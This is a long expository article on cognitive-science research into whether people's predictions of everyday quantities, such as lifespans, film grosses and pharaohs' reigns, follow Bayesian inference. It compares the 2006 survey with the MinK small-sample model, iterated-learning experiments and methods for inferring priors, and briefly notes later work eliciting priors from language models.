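This analysis describes what callers seem to believe, but it cannot show whether they are right. The researchers chose the prior because it matched the answers, so the match is not evidence that the beliefs are accurate. They then noted that the result agrees qualitatively with the power-law view of waiting times if people's predictions are close to optimal, but that assumption is what the survey set out to test.

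The research they cited for the power law gives this argument little support. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied how long tasks wait when a person always does the most important one first. Urgent tasks get done at once while trivial ones can wait almost indefinitely, which produces a power law. He found this pattern in the time people took to reply to e-mails. A telephone box office, however, normally answers callers in order. Barabási treated first-come-first-served service separately, giving consumer support lines as one example, and concluded that waiting times there have an exponential tail as long as no single task can take extremely long.

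The students may still have had a good reason to predict a longer remaining wait for callers who had already waited longer. Someone who rings an unfamiliar box office does not know how busy it is, and 23 minutes on hold suggests that it is very busy. Even if waits at each box office follow an exponential curve, the combined waits from quiet and busy box offices will include more very long ones than any single exponential curve allows.

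The value of 2.43 also assumes uniform sampling, which is doubtful for a caller on hold. Without that assumption, the same answers imply a *γ* of 3.43 and a belief that long waits are considerably rarer.

### Marriages

Both groups predicted how long an acquaintance's marriage would last, and 52% of students answered "forever". That made the students' median answer "forever" too, which left no number to compare with the model, so the researchers dropped the question.

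They did remark that 52% accurately reflects the proportion of marriages that do not end in divorce. The comparison is rough, because the 52% combines marriages that had lasted one year with others that had lasted 23, and couples married for 23 years are much less likely to divorce than newlyweds.

This accuracy is also odd, because if every student had known that slightly more than half of marriages last for life, and had given the more likely outcome, all of them would have answered "forever". An even split is closer to what one would expect if each student had thought of a particular couple, and some of those couples had divorced. A group can reproduce a proportion in this way even if nobody in it knows the proportion.

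### What the medians can show

The questions about pharaohs' reigns and time on hold provide a simple check on whether people use priors at all, because the students saw the same five numbers in both. Judging by the curves fitted to their answers, students told that a pharaoh had ruled for one year predicted a total reign of about 13 years, while those told of one minute on hold predicted a total of about one minute and 20 seconds. At 23, the predictions were about 35 years and 31 minutes. The predictions for reigns add a constant to the number given, whereas those for time on hold multiply it, so the students must have drawn on their beliefs about reigns and queues. This conclusion holds even though they were wrong about pharaohs and nobody knows whether they were right about queues.

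The survey is much less informative about individual students. Suppose three students read about the film that had taken $40 million and predict totals of $45 million, $60 million and $200 million. Their median is $60 million, which matches the model's prediction, but only one of them gave that figure. Each student made only one prediction per quantity, so the researchers could not trace any student's prediction function and compare it with the model.

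Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish later noted a further limit in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009), which was that the survey had used very few values of each known figure. The answers were consistent with people having the right prior, but the prior "remained unobserved". Many distributions could give roughly the same five medians, just as adding nine lines does for most of the poem questions.

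The survey's other limit is that it doesn't show how people turn a belief into an answer. A student who believes that the film will probably gross between $45 million and $110 million in total might always name the median of her distribution. Or she might name any plausible total, choosing the more probable ones more often, and give a different answer if asked again the next day. Lewandowsky and colleagues pointed out that the 2006 answers fit both possibilities, because a large group of students who each picked a total at random from the correct posterior would have the same median answer as a group who all worked out the median exactly.

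The claim of a close match also rests largely on graphs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum plotted the medians against the model's curve and reported no statistical test of the fit. They used the bootstrap to draw error bars showing how precise each median was. In this method, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the actual answers, allowing the same answer to come up more than once, and records the median each time. They did this 1,000 times and plotted 68% confidence intervals, which should miss the true value about a third of the time. Even if the model were exactly right for the five best quantities, about eight of their 25 medians should have error bars that miss its curve. Smaller groups of students also produce longer bars, which makes a match easier.

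Marcus and Davis objected that the graphs show predicted totals, which include the amount already given in the question. Suppose the model predicts that a 96-year-old man will live another five years and a student predicts ten. The totals, 101 and 106, look almost the same on a graph of lifespans, although the student's estimate of the time remaining is twice the model's. The small values in each question are therefore the most informative. Anyone can tell that a film still running after 110 minutes will be at least that long, but predicting a film's length after 30 minutes requires knowing how long films usually are.

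### The authors' conclusions and the first reactions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that their results revealed "a far closer correspondence between optimal statistical inference and everyday cognition" than earlier research had suggested. They rejected both the idea that people judge by heuristics that are insensitive to priors and the use of one vague prior for everything. The survey supports both conclusions well, at least for the quantities it covered, because the form of the students' predictions changed from one quantity to another.

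Griffiths and Tenenbaum went further and claimed that people effectively adopt priors "accurately calibrated to the statistics of relevant events in the world". They limited this claim to a range of everyday prediction tasks and left to future work the question of how widely it applies. The evidence for calibration is more mixed. It is strongest for the lifespans of older men, where the sampling assumption matters little, and weaker for films and poems.

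The press covered the study months before the journal published it. *Bayes rules* (*The Economist*, 2006) reported that the idea of a Bayesian brain had passed its everyday test "with flying colours", and CFO, a publication for finance executives, reprinted the article. The article listed time on hold among the quantities that people had predicted accurately, although the researchers had no true distribution to check the answers against. It also said the students' answers showed that real waiting times follow a power law. It reversed the original finding on marriages, giving 52% as the share that end in divorce.

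Psychologists were more cautious about the conclusion, which Lewandowsky and colleagues called "quite provocative and counter-intuitive" given the many experiments in which people's predictions had departed from optimal statistics. In a later article for the Psychonomic Society, *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus route*, Lewandowsky wrote that people's answers had captured the actual distribution of pharaohs' reigns "surprisingly well", although the answers in the 2006 survey had been about six years too high.

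In *Born to be Bayesian*, a Harvard blog post about *The Economist*'s report, Sebastian Bauhoff asked where the brain gets its information about distributions. The magazine had raised the same question and assumed that people learn their priors from experience, by a process nobody yet understood. It added that some people suspected this process could go badly wrong, so that a few coincidences led someone to a superstition instead of an accurate prior.

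## Does each person know the distribution, or only the group?

The commentators who asked how the brain learns its priors assumed that each brain has them. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) questioned this in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* They objected that the 2006 survey compared only medians with the model, and that the median of many people's guesses can seem to reflect good knowledge of the distribution even if each person knows very little about it.

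Suppose 100 people each know how long one man lived, perhaps a grandfather, and give that figure whenever they are asked how long men live. About a third of them will be more than 16 years away from the true average of 75. The median of their answers will usually be within two or three years of it, because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. People often call this effect the wisdom of crowds. Anyone who saw only the median would conclude that people know the average lifespan, although none of the 100 does.

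### A model with two memories

Mozer and colleagues built a model called MinK, in which each person remembers only *k* cases of a quantity. The cases are a random sample from the real distribution, and the person came across them before the experiment. To predict a total from an observed value *t*, the person follows four steps:

1. Recall the *k* cases, such as the ages at which *k* men died.
2. Discard any case smaller than *t*.
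3. If any cases remain, answer with the smallest.
4. If none remain, increase *t* by a fixed proportion *g* and give the result.

Suppose a student remembers two men, one who died at 68 and one at 84. For a man of 18 or 60, she predicts death at 68, the smaller of the two ages. For a man of 75, only the second case is still possible, so she predicts 84. For a man of 96, neither case is possible, so she has to guess. With *g* at 0.3, she adds 30% to his age and predicts 125.

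Her predictions rise in jumps. She predicts no more years for a man of 68, but another 15 for a man of 69. The predictions of a student with different memories would jump at different ages, so taking the median over many students smooths out the jumps. The table shows the medians that a large crowd of such students would produce if each remembered two lifespans drawn at random from the bell curve used earlier.

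| Man's age | Student who remembers 68 and 84 (*g* = 0.3) | Crowd median (*g* = 0.3) | Crowd median (*g* = 0.03) | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 68 | 66 | 66 | 71 |
| 60 | 68 | 74 | 73 | 76 |
| 75 | 84 | 88 | 80 | 85 |
| 96 | 125 | 125 | 99 | 101 |

For ages up to 75, the crowd with *g* at 0.3 stays within about five years of the Bayesian prediction. It does about as well at predicting how long pharaohs reigned. If everyone remembered two reigns from the historical records, the crowd would predict total reigns of about 10, 17 and 30 years for pharaohs who had ruled for 1, 11 and 23 years. The Bayesian predictions from the same records are 7.5, 17.5 and 29.5 years.

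MinK comes this close partly because it picks the smallest remaining case. This favours low totals, as dividing by *T* does in the Bayesian calculation. People using this heuristic don't do that division and have no idea of the distribution's shape. They are sensitive to priors only because the two cases each of them remembers come from the real world.

### How well MinK fitted the survey

Mozer and colleagues compared both models with the medians from the 2006 survey, using a normalised error that is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a model that always gives the mean answer. With *k* set to 2 and *g* to 0.3 for every quantity, MinK had the lower error on five of the eight. They concluded that "individual minds may reason from only a small number of instances".

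MinK failed badly on lifespans, where its error was 1.26 and the Bayesian model's was 0.26. The table above shows why. When the question is about a man of 96, about four in five people who remember two lifespans will find that neither is that long, so the crowd's median is their guess of 125. When Mozer and colleagues cut *g* to 0.03, that guess fell to 99 and the problem went away.

The Bayesian model also did badly on film run times. Its error was 1.06, slightly worse than giving the mean answer every time, although Griffiths and Tenenbaum had called the students' answers for run times indistinguishable from optimal. The measure is harsh here because it divides by the variation in predicted run times. Most films last about the same time, so that variation is small and even small misses produce a large error. But the result confirms that a curve can look close to the data on a graph of totals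 and still predict almost none of the differences between the answers.

The comparison favoured MinK in one respect, because Mozer and colleagues could adjust *k* and *g* to fit the answers, while the Bayesian model had nothing to adjust. Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that *g* is particularly helpful because, for large values of *t*, the Bayesian prediction is a straight line under all three standard priors, and so is a proportional guess. They also objected to the separate value for lifespans. A person who knows to add 30% to a film's takings but only 3% to an old man's age already knows something about how the two quantities are distributed, which is the kind of knowledge Griffiths and Tenenbaum had claimed people have.

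MinK's predictions also become implausible when people remember many cases. Someone who remembered 1,000 lifespans would almost certainly know of a man who died within a few months of turning 60, so under MinK they would predict that a 60-year-old was about to die. Mozer and colleagues tried other small-sample models that approach the Bayesian answer as *k* increases, and in these the value of *k* made less difference to the fit. People who remember two cases and people who remember many can therefore produce similar medians, so the medians are a poor guide to how many cases each person knows.

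Mozer and colleagues also looked at how much people's answers varied. If every student knew the true distribution of lifespans and answered with the posterior median, they would all predict that a man of 18 will live to 71, but the students' answers differed. MinK explains this without another assumption, since people remember different cases. If each person remembered two cases, the middle half of the predictions for the 18-year-old would range from 57 to 75. Mozer and colleagues found the variability in the survey more consistent with small samples than with accurate knowledge of the distributions.

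This is a good argument against the idea that everyone knows the distribution and reports its median. It is much weaker if people know the distribution but answer with a random draw from the posterior, because the middle half of their answers for the 18-year-old would then run from about 60 to 82. People would also disagree if each had a complete prior but some centred it on 70 and others on 80. Researchers needed many answers from the same person to tell these possibilities apart.

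### Turning each answer into the next question

Lewandowsky and colleagues, including Griffiths, explained why it is difficult to test MinK by asking each person about many different ages and seeing which model fits better. MinK's predictions depend on which cases a person happens to remember, and the researcher does not know them. Estimating them from the answers would add an adjustable number for every case and make the model very flexible. Drawing new cases for each question would average over many samples, but the central idea of MinK is that each person has only one.

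They used *iterated learning* instead, a procedure in which each answer generates the next question. A participant might predict that a man of 39 will live to 78. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 78, say 22, and later asks about a man of 22. If the participant answers 75, the next age comes from between 0 and 75.

The method grew out of research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who share a prior and use Bayes' rule. They proved that if each learner samples from the posterior, the distribution of answers along the chain approaches the prior, whatever data the first learner was given.

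Suppose a reader believes that three quarters of poems have ten lines and the rest have 40. She hears a line's number and guesses the length of the poem. For her next question, a computer picks a random line from a poem of the length she guessed. If the line number is above 10, she has to answer "40". If it is 10 or below, the odds are twelve to one that the poem is short, so by sampling from her posterior she answers "ten" with probability 12/13 and "40" with probability 1/13.

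If the latest answers in 400 such chains already match her prior, 300 are "ten" and 100 are "40". The next line number is 10 or below for all 300 short poems and for about 25 of the long ones. She answers "ten" to 300 of those 325 questions and "40" to 25. The other 75 long poems produce a higher number, so she answers "40" to all of them. The totals are again 300 and 100, so the answers still match her prior. The procedure also moves any other set of answers towards her prior. If all 400 chains start from a 40-line poem, she answers "ten" in about 92 of them after one round and in about 292 after ten rounds.

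The result depends on the reader sampling her answers. If she always named the more probable length, she would answer "ten" to every number up to 10, and a chain that reached "ten" would stay there. All 400 chains would end at ten lines and would not show that she also knows of longer poems.

A MinK user's chain gets stuck in a similar way. Suppose the student who remembers lifespans of 68 and 84 starts with a man of 96 and guesses 125. If the next age is 80, she answers 84. The age after that comes from between 0 and 84, so there is about a four in five chance that it will be 68 or less and she will answer 68. She will then never see an age above 68, so she will keep answering 68. Any MinK user ends up repeating the smallest case she remembers, whatever the value of *g*.

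Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated 5,000 chains per quantity for MinK users with two memories each. After ten questions, at least 94% of the chains had settled on a constant answer for every quantity except film grosses. Only 77% had settled for films, because someone who remembers a film that earned almost nothing needs more questions before her answers fall to that amount. In the second half of a 20-question chain, a MinK user will therefore nearly always repeat herself, while a Bayesian who samples will still vary her answers and give higher ones when the number in the question is high.

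### The 2009 experiment

Lewandowsky and colleagues recruited 35 people at the University of Western Australia and the University of Louisiana. Each person answered 160 questions, in eight chains of 20. The chains covered the quantities from the 2006 survey except terms in the US House of Representatives, which the Australians were unlikely to know much about. Each chain began with one of five values, almost all the same as in the 2006 survey. The computer mixed the questions from all eight chains in random order, which must have made it harder for people to notice that their earlier answers were being used in later questions.

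The starting values soon stopped mattering. Answers from chains with different starting values no longer differed significantly after one to four questions, but the researchers' test was weak because only about seven people began from each value. For pharaohs, it detected no difference even on the first question, when some people read about a pharaoh in the first year of his reign and others about one in his 23rd. The median answers to those two questions had differed by about 20 years in the 2006 survey. The researchers also plotted the median answers for films and poems, which came together within about five questions. They analysed only the last ten answers in each chain, which leaves a reasonable margin.

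The researchers left out time on hold, because nobody knows its true distribution, and marriages, because these differ too much between Australia and the United States. For each of the other six quantities, they pooled the last ten answers from each of the 35 people and compared them with each model's predictions at evenly spaced percentiles, from the 2nd to the 98th. The deviations in the table are typical differences between the two (root mean squares), in the units of each quantity.

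| Quantity | Bayesian model, *r*² | Bayesian model, deviation | MinK with *k* = 2, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film grosses ($ million) | .99 | 34.59 | 125.15 |
| Poem lengths (lines) | .98 | 3.56 | 2.86 |
| Lifespans (years) | .95 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Pharaohs' reigns (years) | .99 | 3.33 | 16.85 |
| Film run times (minutes) | .79 | 10.74 | 18.55 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | .89 | 6.97 | 10.92 |
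| Mean | .93 | 11.10 | 30.13 |

The *r*² values are less impressive than they sound, because two lists of numbers sorted from smallest to largest nearly always correlate strongly, even if one list is twice as spread out as the other. The deviations are more informative, because they increase whenever the answers are too high, too low or too widely spread.

On average, the Bayesian model's deviation was little more than a third of MinK's. That average combines dollars, lines, years and minutes, and film grosses dominate it. Without films, the Bayesian model's advantage is smaller but still clear, with a mean deviation of 6.4 against MinK's 11.1. MinK fitted slightly better on poems and lifespans. Its mean deviation rose to 39.48 with five remembered cases and 43.73 with ten.

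Lewandowsky and colleagues also treated the two models slightly differently. They calculated the Bayesian predictions from the actual questions each person had seen, which depended on the person's earlier answers. Someone who overestimated how long pharaohs ruled would tend to get questions about pharaohs who had already ruled for a long time, and this raised the Bayesian predictions as well. MinK's predictions came from simulations that did not use the questions people had seen. The researchers adjusted the Bayesian predictions because ten answers per person are a small sample, and for poems the adjustment removed nearly all of the mismatch. When they compared people's answers directly with the real distributions, the answers for pharaohs and film grosses had the wrong spread, and those for run times and cakes seemed to have the wrong shape.

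The strongest evidence against MinK came from individuals' answers. For each person and quantity, the researchers fitted a straight line to the last ten answers to see whether they rose with the number in the question. For a MinK user who has settled on a constant, the line has a slope of zero.

| Quantity | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or below (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Film grosses | 0.86 | 1 |
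| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 |
| Lifespans | 0.22 | 9 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 |
| Film run times | 0.13 | 16 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 |

All six average slopes were significantly above zero, and also above the small average slopes in simulations of MinK users who had not yet settled. Nearly half the slopes for run times were zero or below, but the Bayesian prediction is also almost flat until a film has lasted about as long as an average film, so a flat line in that range is not evidence for MinK. For poems, where MinK had matched the pooled answers slightly better, 32 of the 35 people still gave higher answers to higher line numbers. MinK predicted the group's answers well and the individuals' answers badly, the reverse of what its inventors had intended.

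The researchers tested these slopes only against zero, so the results rule out MinK but do not show that people followed the Bayesian curves. Films are the clearest case. Under the fitted power law, the posterior median rises by $1.50 for every extra dollar of takings so far. People's average slope was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.02. The average line predicts a total of about $45 million for a film that has taken $1 million and about $130 million for one that has taken $100 million. The power law gives $1.5 million and $150 million. A few people with very high answers can raise the average line, so the gap may exaggerate the typical person's error. Still, many participants seem to have known little about the large number of films that earn almost nothing.

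People's predictions for pharaohs' reigns were too long, as they were in 2006. The average line predicts total reigns of about 17, 25 and 35 years for pharaohs who have ruled for 1, 11 and 23 years, which is roughly six to ten years too high. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people "use the correct prior", but that conclusion is too generous for pharaohs' reigns.

The experiment gives good evidence that individuals use more than two fixed memories, which answers part of Mozer and colleagues' objection. But to compare people's beliefs with the real distributions, the researchers had to pool the answers of all 35 participants, because ten answers from one person are too few to show the shape of that person's prior. If half the participants had thought that cakes bake quickly and the other half that they bake slowly, the pooled answers might still have resembled the real range of baking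 times. We can therefore be much more confident that each person has something like a prior than we can be about its accuracy.

### What the chains recover

Nobody can observe a person's prior or how she turns it into an answer. Someone with too narrow a prior who answers carelessly might produce the same chain of answers as someone with an accurate prior who samples from the posterior. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the prior from the way people use it by looking at the answers alone. They therefore also offered a weaker conclusion, that whatever people do is equivalent to using the correct prior and sampling from the posterior.

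Evidence from other tasks suggests that pure sampling is an idealisation. In *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates*, Sanborn and Beierholm (2016) had people estimate numbers of objects and sizes of areas, and found that their answers fell between sampling from the posterior and choosing its most probable value. In the poem example, a reader who did this would answer "ten" more often than her prior warrants, so her chain would make short poems look more common than she believes they are.

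The uniform sampling assumption also matters here. The computer chose each number at random from the range up to the last answer, but the participants did not know this. Someone who treats a man's age only as a minimum for his lifespan will draw her answer from her prior above that age, without favouring shorter lives. Her chain then converges on her prior multiplied by *T*, which gives too much weight to large totals. This would raise the average lifespan by only three or four years, but it would make blockbusters look far more common than she believes they are.

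Lewandowsky and colleagues took the match with the real distributions as evidence both that people's priors are accurate and that iterated learning reveals those priors. A close match supports both claims, because it would otherwise be a coincidence. A poor match, such as the one for run times, could mean either that people have the wrong prior or that the chain failed to recover it. The method had earlier support from an experiment in which people learned how one quantity depends on another, such as stopping distance on speed. Whether the chains began with a falling line, a curve or random points, they all ended with a rising straight line within eight rounds, and psychologists already knew that people find this relationship the easiest to learn. The case against MinK doesn't rely on the match with the real distributions, only on the fact that a person with a fixed set of cases must end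 up repeating the smallest one.

Researchers later applied the method to language models. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 questions with OpenAI's GPT-4 for each of the six quantities analysed in 2009. Judging by eye from published graphs, they found that its most common answers matched people's, although it gave more realistic reigns for pharaohs. In a 2025 version of the paper, they added that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than people's. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the method can produce a false prior if a model does not sample. Cui and Yu gave models the result of ten coin tosses and asked for the number of heads in 100. A model that always scales the result up, answering 70 after seven heads, will drift from round to round until it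 happens to get no heads or ten heads, and then stay there. Its prior will appear to be that every coin always lands the same way up. GPT-4o mini behaved like this, but on lifespans all six models they tested reached similar answers wherever the chains began. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) inferred priors without chains, using the probabilities that models assign to each possible answer, but they studied social stereotypes rather than everyday quantities.

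### Fixed cases and fresh ones

MinK's failure would matter little if a small change could fix it. Lewandowsky and colleagues considered two variants that also give each person a fixed handful of cases. In RandK, the person picks at random among the remembered cases that are not too small. The student who remembers 68 and 84 would switch between those two answers but never give a third, except when she had to guess. In MeanK, she averages those cases instead, so she would answer 76 for any man up to 68 and 84 for any man from 69 to 84. Once the ages in her chain had fallen to 84 or below, she would give only those two answers. People's answers varied more than either model allows.

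A different kind of small-sample model remains possible, in which a person has a large store of cases but recalls only a few at a time, and different ones for each question. Asked about a man of 60, she might recall deaths at 52, 71 and 90. She discards the 52 and picks one of the others at random, with probability proportional to one divided by the lifespan. This gives 71 a 56% chance and 90 a 44% chance. Asked again, she might recall deaths at 64, 77 and 80. Statisticians call this procedure *importance sampling*, and its answers are approximately random draws from the Bayesian posterior.

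Lewandowsky and colleagues accepted that their experiment could not distinguish someone who knew the whole distribution from someone who consulted a few cases at a time from a reasonably large store. They also noted that Vul and Pashler had found in 2008 that one person's repeated guesses behave like draws from an internal distribution. On this view, Mozer and colleagues could be right that people consult only a few cases at a time, and wrong only in supposing that people know no others.

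A large store of remembered cases is plausible for films or cakes, since most adults have come across hundreds of films and dozens of recipes. It is much less plausible for pharaohs, because few students could say how long even two of them reigned. Yet 32 of the 35 participants raised their predictions when a pharaoh had already ruled for longer. If they were recalling cases, these were probably modern monarchs, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already suspected were the basis for the 2006 answers.

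## Later experiments on multiple observations and individual priors

Every question so far has given people a single figure, such as one age or one line number. With only one figure, an unusual prior and a faulty calculation can lead to the same answer, and further observations help to distinguish them. The rules of probability determine how much a second or third figure should change a prediction, so researchers can check whether people's answers change in the right way even if nobody knows the true distribution.

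Griffiths and Tenenbaum reported five experiments of this kind in *Predicting the future as Bayesian inference*. They varied how many observations people had, what they knew beforehand, and whether the observations were independent. Some participants read descriptions of the problems, while others experienced them directly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already set out a Bayesian account of such predictions in a 2000 conference paper, *Teacakes, Trains, Taxicabs and Toxins*.

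### Several observations in place of one

Suppose trains on a railway line run at regular intervals, but a visitor doesn't know how long the intervals are. A display on the platform shows how many minutes have passed since the last train. She arrives at random times on three days, and the display shows 2, 5 and 9 minutes.

This problem suits the uniform sampling assumption better than most of the 2006 questions do. She always arrives during a gap between trains, however long it is, so long gaps are no easier to find than short ones, and Caves's objection doesn't apply.

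If the gap is *T* minutes, the likelihood of each reading is 1/*T*, provided that *T* is at least as large as the reading. The readings are independent, so their likelihoods multiply. For *n* readings, the combined likelihood is 1/*T*^*n* for every *T* from the largest reading upwards, and zero below that. With a power-law prior, the posterior median is

Prediction = 2^(1/(*γ* + *n* − 1)) × the largest reading

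With one reading, this is the formula used earlier for films. As *n* grows, the multiple shrinks towards one, so the prediction approaches the largest reading.

This is because a long gap would make the readings unlikely. If trains ran every 18 minutes, she would have arrived in the first half of the gap on all three days, which has a one in eight chance. One reading of 9 minutes favours a 10-minute gap over an 18-minute one by a factor of only 1.8, but three readings of 9 minutes or less favour it by a factor of 1.8³, or nearly six.

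Additional readings also reduce the influence of the prior. The table compares a visitor who has only Gott's vague prior (*γ* = 1) with one who believes long gaps are rare (*γ* = 3). The largest reading is 9 minutes in every row.

| Independent readings | Predicted gap, vague prior | Predicted gap, prior favouring short gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| 3 | 11.3 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
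| 10 | 9.6 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The two visitors disagree by almost seven minutes after one reading but by only a few seconds after ten. People who use Bayes' rule should therefore rely heavily on background knowledge when they have few observations and much less when they have many. Experiments can test whether people do this by showing them several observations and varying their background knowledge.

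### Observations that depend on one another

Now suppose the visitor sees the same three figures during a single wait. The display shows 2 minutes when she arrives, and she is still on the platform when it shows 5 and then 9. Only her arrival time was random, because once she has arrived, the display will reach 5 and 9 unless a train comes first. The later readings therefore rule out gaps of less than 9 minutes but don't add further factors of 1/*T*. Her prediction should be the same as if she had arrived at 9 minutes and looked once.

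| Readings so far | Predicted gap, three separate days | Predicted gap, one continuous wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 and 5 | 7.1 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 11.3 minutes | 18 minutes |

Both columns use the vague prior. The same three numbers lead to predictions that differ by more than half, only because she got the numbers in different ways. During the continuous wait, each look at the display gives her reason to expect a longer gap, and after 9 minutes she should expect to wait another 9. If she wrongly treated the three readings as independent, she would expect to wait only about two more minutes.

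The same correction applies to other forms of dependence. If three passengers read the same display at the same moment and each tells her that it shows 9 minutes, she has only one observation and should still predict 18 minutes.

### Which simple rules the experiments could rule out

*Predicting the future as Bayesian inference* concludes that people combined prior knowledge with observations in a way consistent with the Bayesian model, "ruling out some simple heuristics". The railway example shows why an experiment often needs several observations to rule out such heuristics.

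Multiplying the largest observation by a constant can match the Bayesian answer exactly when there is only one observation, as "add half" does for films. With three independent observations, the same constant makes the prediction too high, because the correct multiple is smaller. Multiplying the most recent observation has the same problem, and the prediction also depends on the order of the observations.

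The Bayesian prediction depends only on the largest reading and the number of readings, so it is 11.3 minutes for readings of 2, 5 and 9, for 8, 8 and 9, and for 1, 1 and 9. Doubling the average is a tempting rule, since a random arrival falls halfway through the gap on average. It gives a similar answer for the first set, 10.7 minutes, but 16.7 for the second and 7.3 for the third. The last answer is impossible because a gap has already lasted 9 minutes.

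MinK, the model in which a person recalls a few cases and answers with the smallest one that is still possible, has a similar weakness. Someone who remembers railway lines with gaps of 10 and 20 minutes will answer "10" after one reading of 9 minutes, and "10" again after ten readings of 9 minutes or less. In its original form, MinK ignores the number of observations. If people's answers changed with that number while the largest observation stayed the same, this would be evidence against the model, independent of the evidence from iterated learning.

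None of these tests depends on whether people's priors are accurate. The 2006 survey mainly tested whether people know how lifespans and film grosses are distributed, whereas the later experiments tested how people use the knowledge they have. A student could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by combining observations perfectly but misjudging how long pharaohs reigned, or by knowing how film grosses are distributed but treating three reports of one event as three events.

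Direct experience makes the test harder in one respect, because a person on the platform has to notice that the three readings come from different days and remember them, whereas participants given a written problem can be told this. A written problem is also easier to treat as an exercise in arithmetic. Because the evidence comes from both formats, the wording of the questions is less likely to have produced the result.

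However, average answers can match a model even if individual participants don't follow it. If half of the participants ignored the number of observations and the other half reacted to it too strongly, their average could still move by about the right amount. Lu and colleagues (2023), who studied predictions about COVID-19, say that people's predictions in the 2006 and 2011 papers matched real-world statistics "at least on the group level".

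### Working backwards from answers to a prior

In *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge*, Tauber and Steyvers (2013) started with people's answers and calculated which prior was most likely to have produced them. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had instead taken a prior from public records and calculated what people should answer.

Their method applies Bayes' rule twice. A student uses it to get from her prior and the observed figure to a posterior for the total, and then gives an answer. The researcher doesn't know the student's prior, so he treats it as the unknown quantity and her answers as the observations. He works in four steps:

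1. Choose a candidate prior, such as a bell curve for lifespans with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 12.
2. Calculate the posterior that a student with this prior would have after reading each question.
3. Calculate how probable her actual answers would be if each were a single random draw from that posterior.
4. Repeat this for other candidates, and give more weight to those that make the answers more probable.

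Tauber and Steyvers considered three families of priors: Gaussian, Erlang and power-law (which they called Pareto). There are too many combinations of family and parameters to check one by one, so they used a computer search that visits each combination in proportion to its probability.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a student predicts that films that have taken $1 million, $10 million and $40 million so far will take $3 million, $20 million and $60 million in total. Suppose also that the researcher considers only three power laws and treats them as equally probable at the start.

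| Candidate *γ* | Multiple it implies | Probability of the answers, relative to *γ* = 1 | Researcher's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 1.71 (the real distribution) | 1.5 | 1.05 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.33 | 14% |

The answers are evidence against *γ* = 3, but they barely distinguish someone who knows the real distribution of film grosses from someone who follows Gott's rule. If each answer were an independent draw, even five would leave *γ* uncertain by about 45% in either direction. For a person whose true multiple is 1.5, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1. With 115 answers, the uncertainty falls to about 9% and the range narrows to 1.45 to 1.56.

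### The priors of 25 students

Tauber and Steyvers asked 25 undergraduates all five versions of seven questions from the 2006 survey, leaving out cakes and marriages. They added an eighth question, also in five versions, set in the year 2075, when "medical science has advanced significantly". Each student answered all 40 questions one at a time in random order. If a student gave a total below the figure in the question, the researchers dropped all five of that student's answers about that quantity. This removed five students from the analysis of terms in the US House of Representatives, but at most two from each of the other analyses for which the researchers reported numbers.

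Unlike the 2006 survey, this design recorded how the same person responded to five different values. But the researchers pooled the answers and inferred one prior per question for the whole group. The film prior, for example, came from 115 answers by 23 students. The results therefore describe what a single imaginary student would have to believe to produce everyone's answers.

The inferred priors had much the same form as the real distributions for all six quantities with public records. For every question, the analysis put all of the probability on one of the three families. This is better evidence about form than the 2006 medians provided, because the analysis uses every answer and compares the families directly. But the certainty applies only to the choice among those three families, and it is exaggerated because one student's five answers are not independent. A student who thinks that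 films earn more than they do will probably overestimate all five.

The match in position was less exact. The priors for lifespans, film run times and pharaohs' reigns were shifted slightly too far towards long durations. Some students also overestimated film grosses and terms in the House, two of the quantities for which Griffiths and Tenenbaum had called the medians indistinguishable from optimal. Tauber and Steyvers thought most of these differences probably reflected real errors in people's beliefs.

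They explained one difference otherwise. The life table includes infant deaths, but the inferred prior for lifespans does not. The youngest man in the questions was 18, so the answers contained no information about what students believed about deaths before that age. The method can recover a prior only over the range that the questions cover.

### How the assumptions affect the inferred prior

Some of the apparent errors may also come from the uniform sampling assumption, which the researchers kept. Caves's objection to that assumption applies to the pharaoh question, which includes a date, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long reign than in a short one.

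Suppose that students understood this, knew the true distribution of reigns and sampled their answers from the correct posterior. A researcher who assumed uniform sampling would then attribute their high answers to a belief in longer reigns. With the five values in the survey, the researcher would infer an average reign of about 30 years, although the average is about 19 in both the records and the students' prior. The shift that Tauber and Steyvers found for pharaohs could therefore arise without any mistake about how long pharaohs reigned. The 35 undergraduates who guessed 30 years when asked directly for a typical reign are better evidence of a mistake, because their answer doesn't depend on a sampling assumption.

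The assumption that each answer is a random draw from the posterior matters too. Tauber and Steyvers adopted it mainly because it simplified the calculation, though they cited some evidence for it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had assumed in 2006 that people give the posterior median. If every student knew the real distribution of film grosses and gave the median, every answer would be one and a half times the takings so far. Because of this lack of variation, the method would infer a *γ* of about 2.47 instead of 1.71, and students with a perfect prior would appear to underestimate the number of blockbusters.

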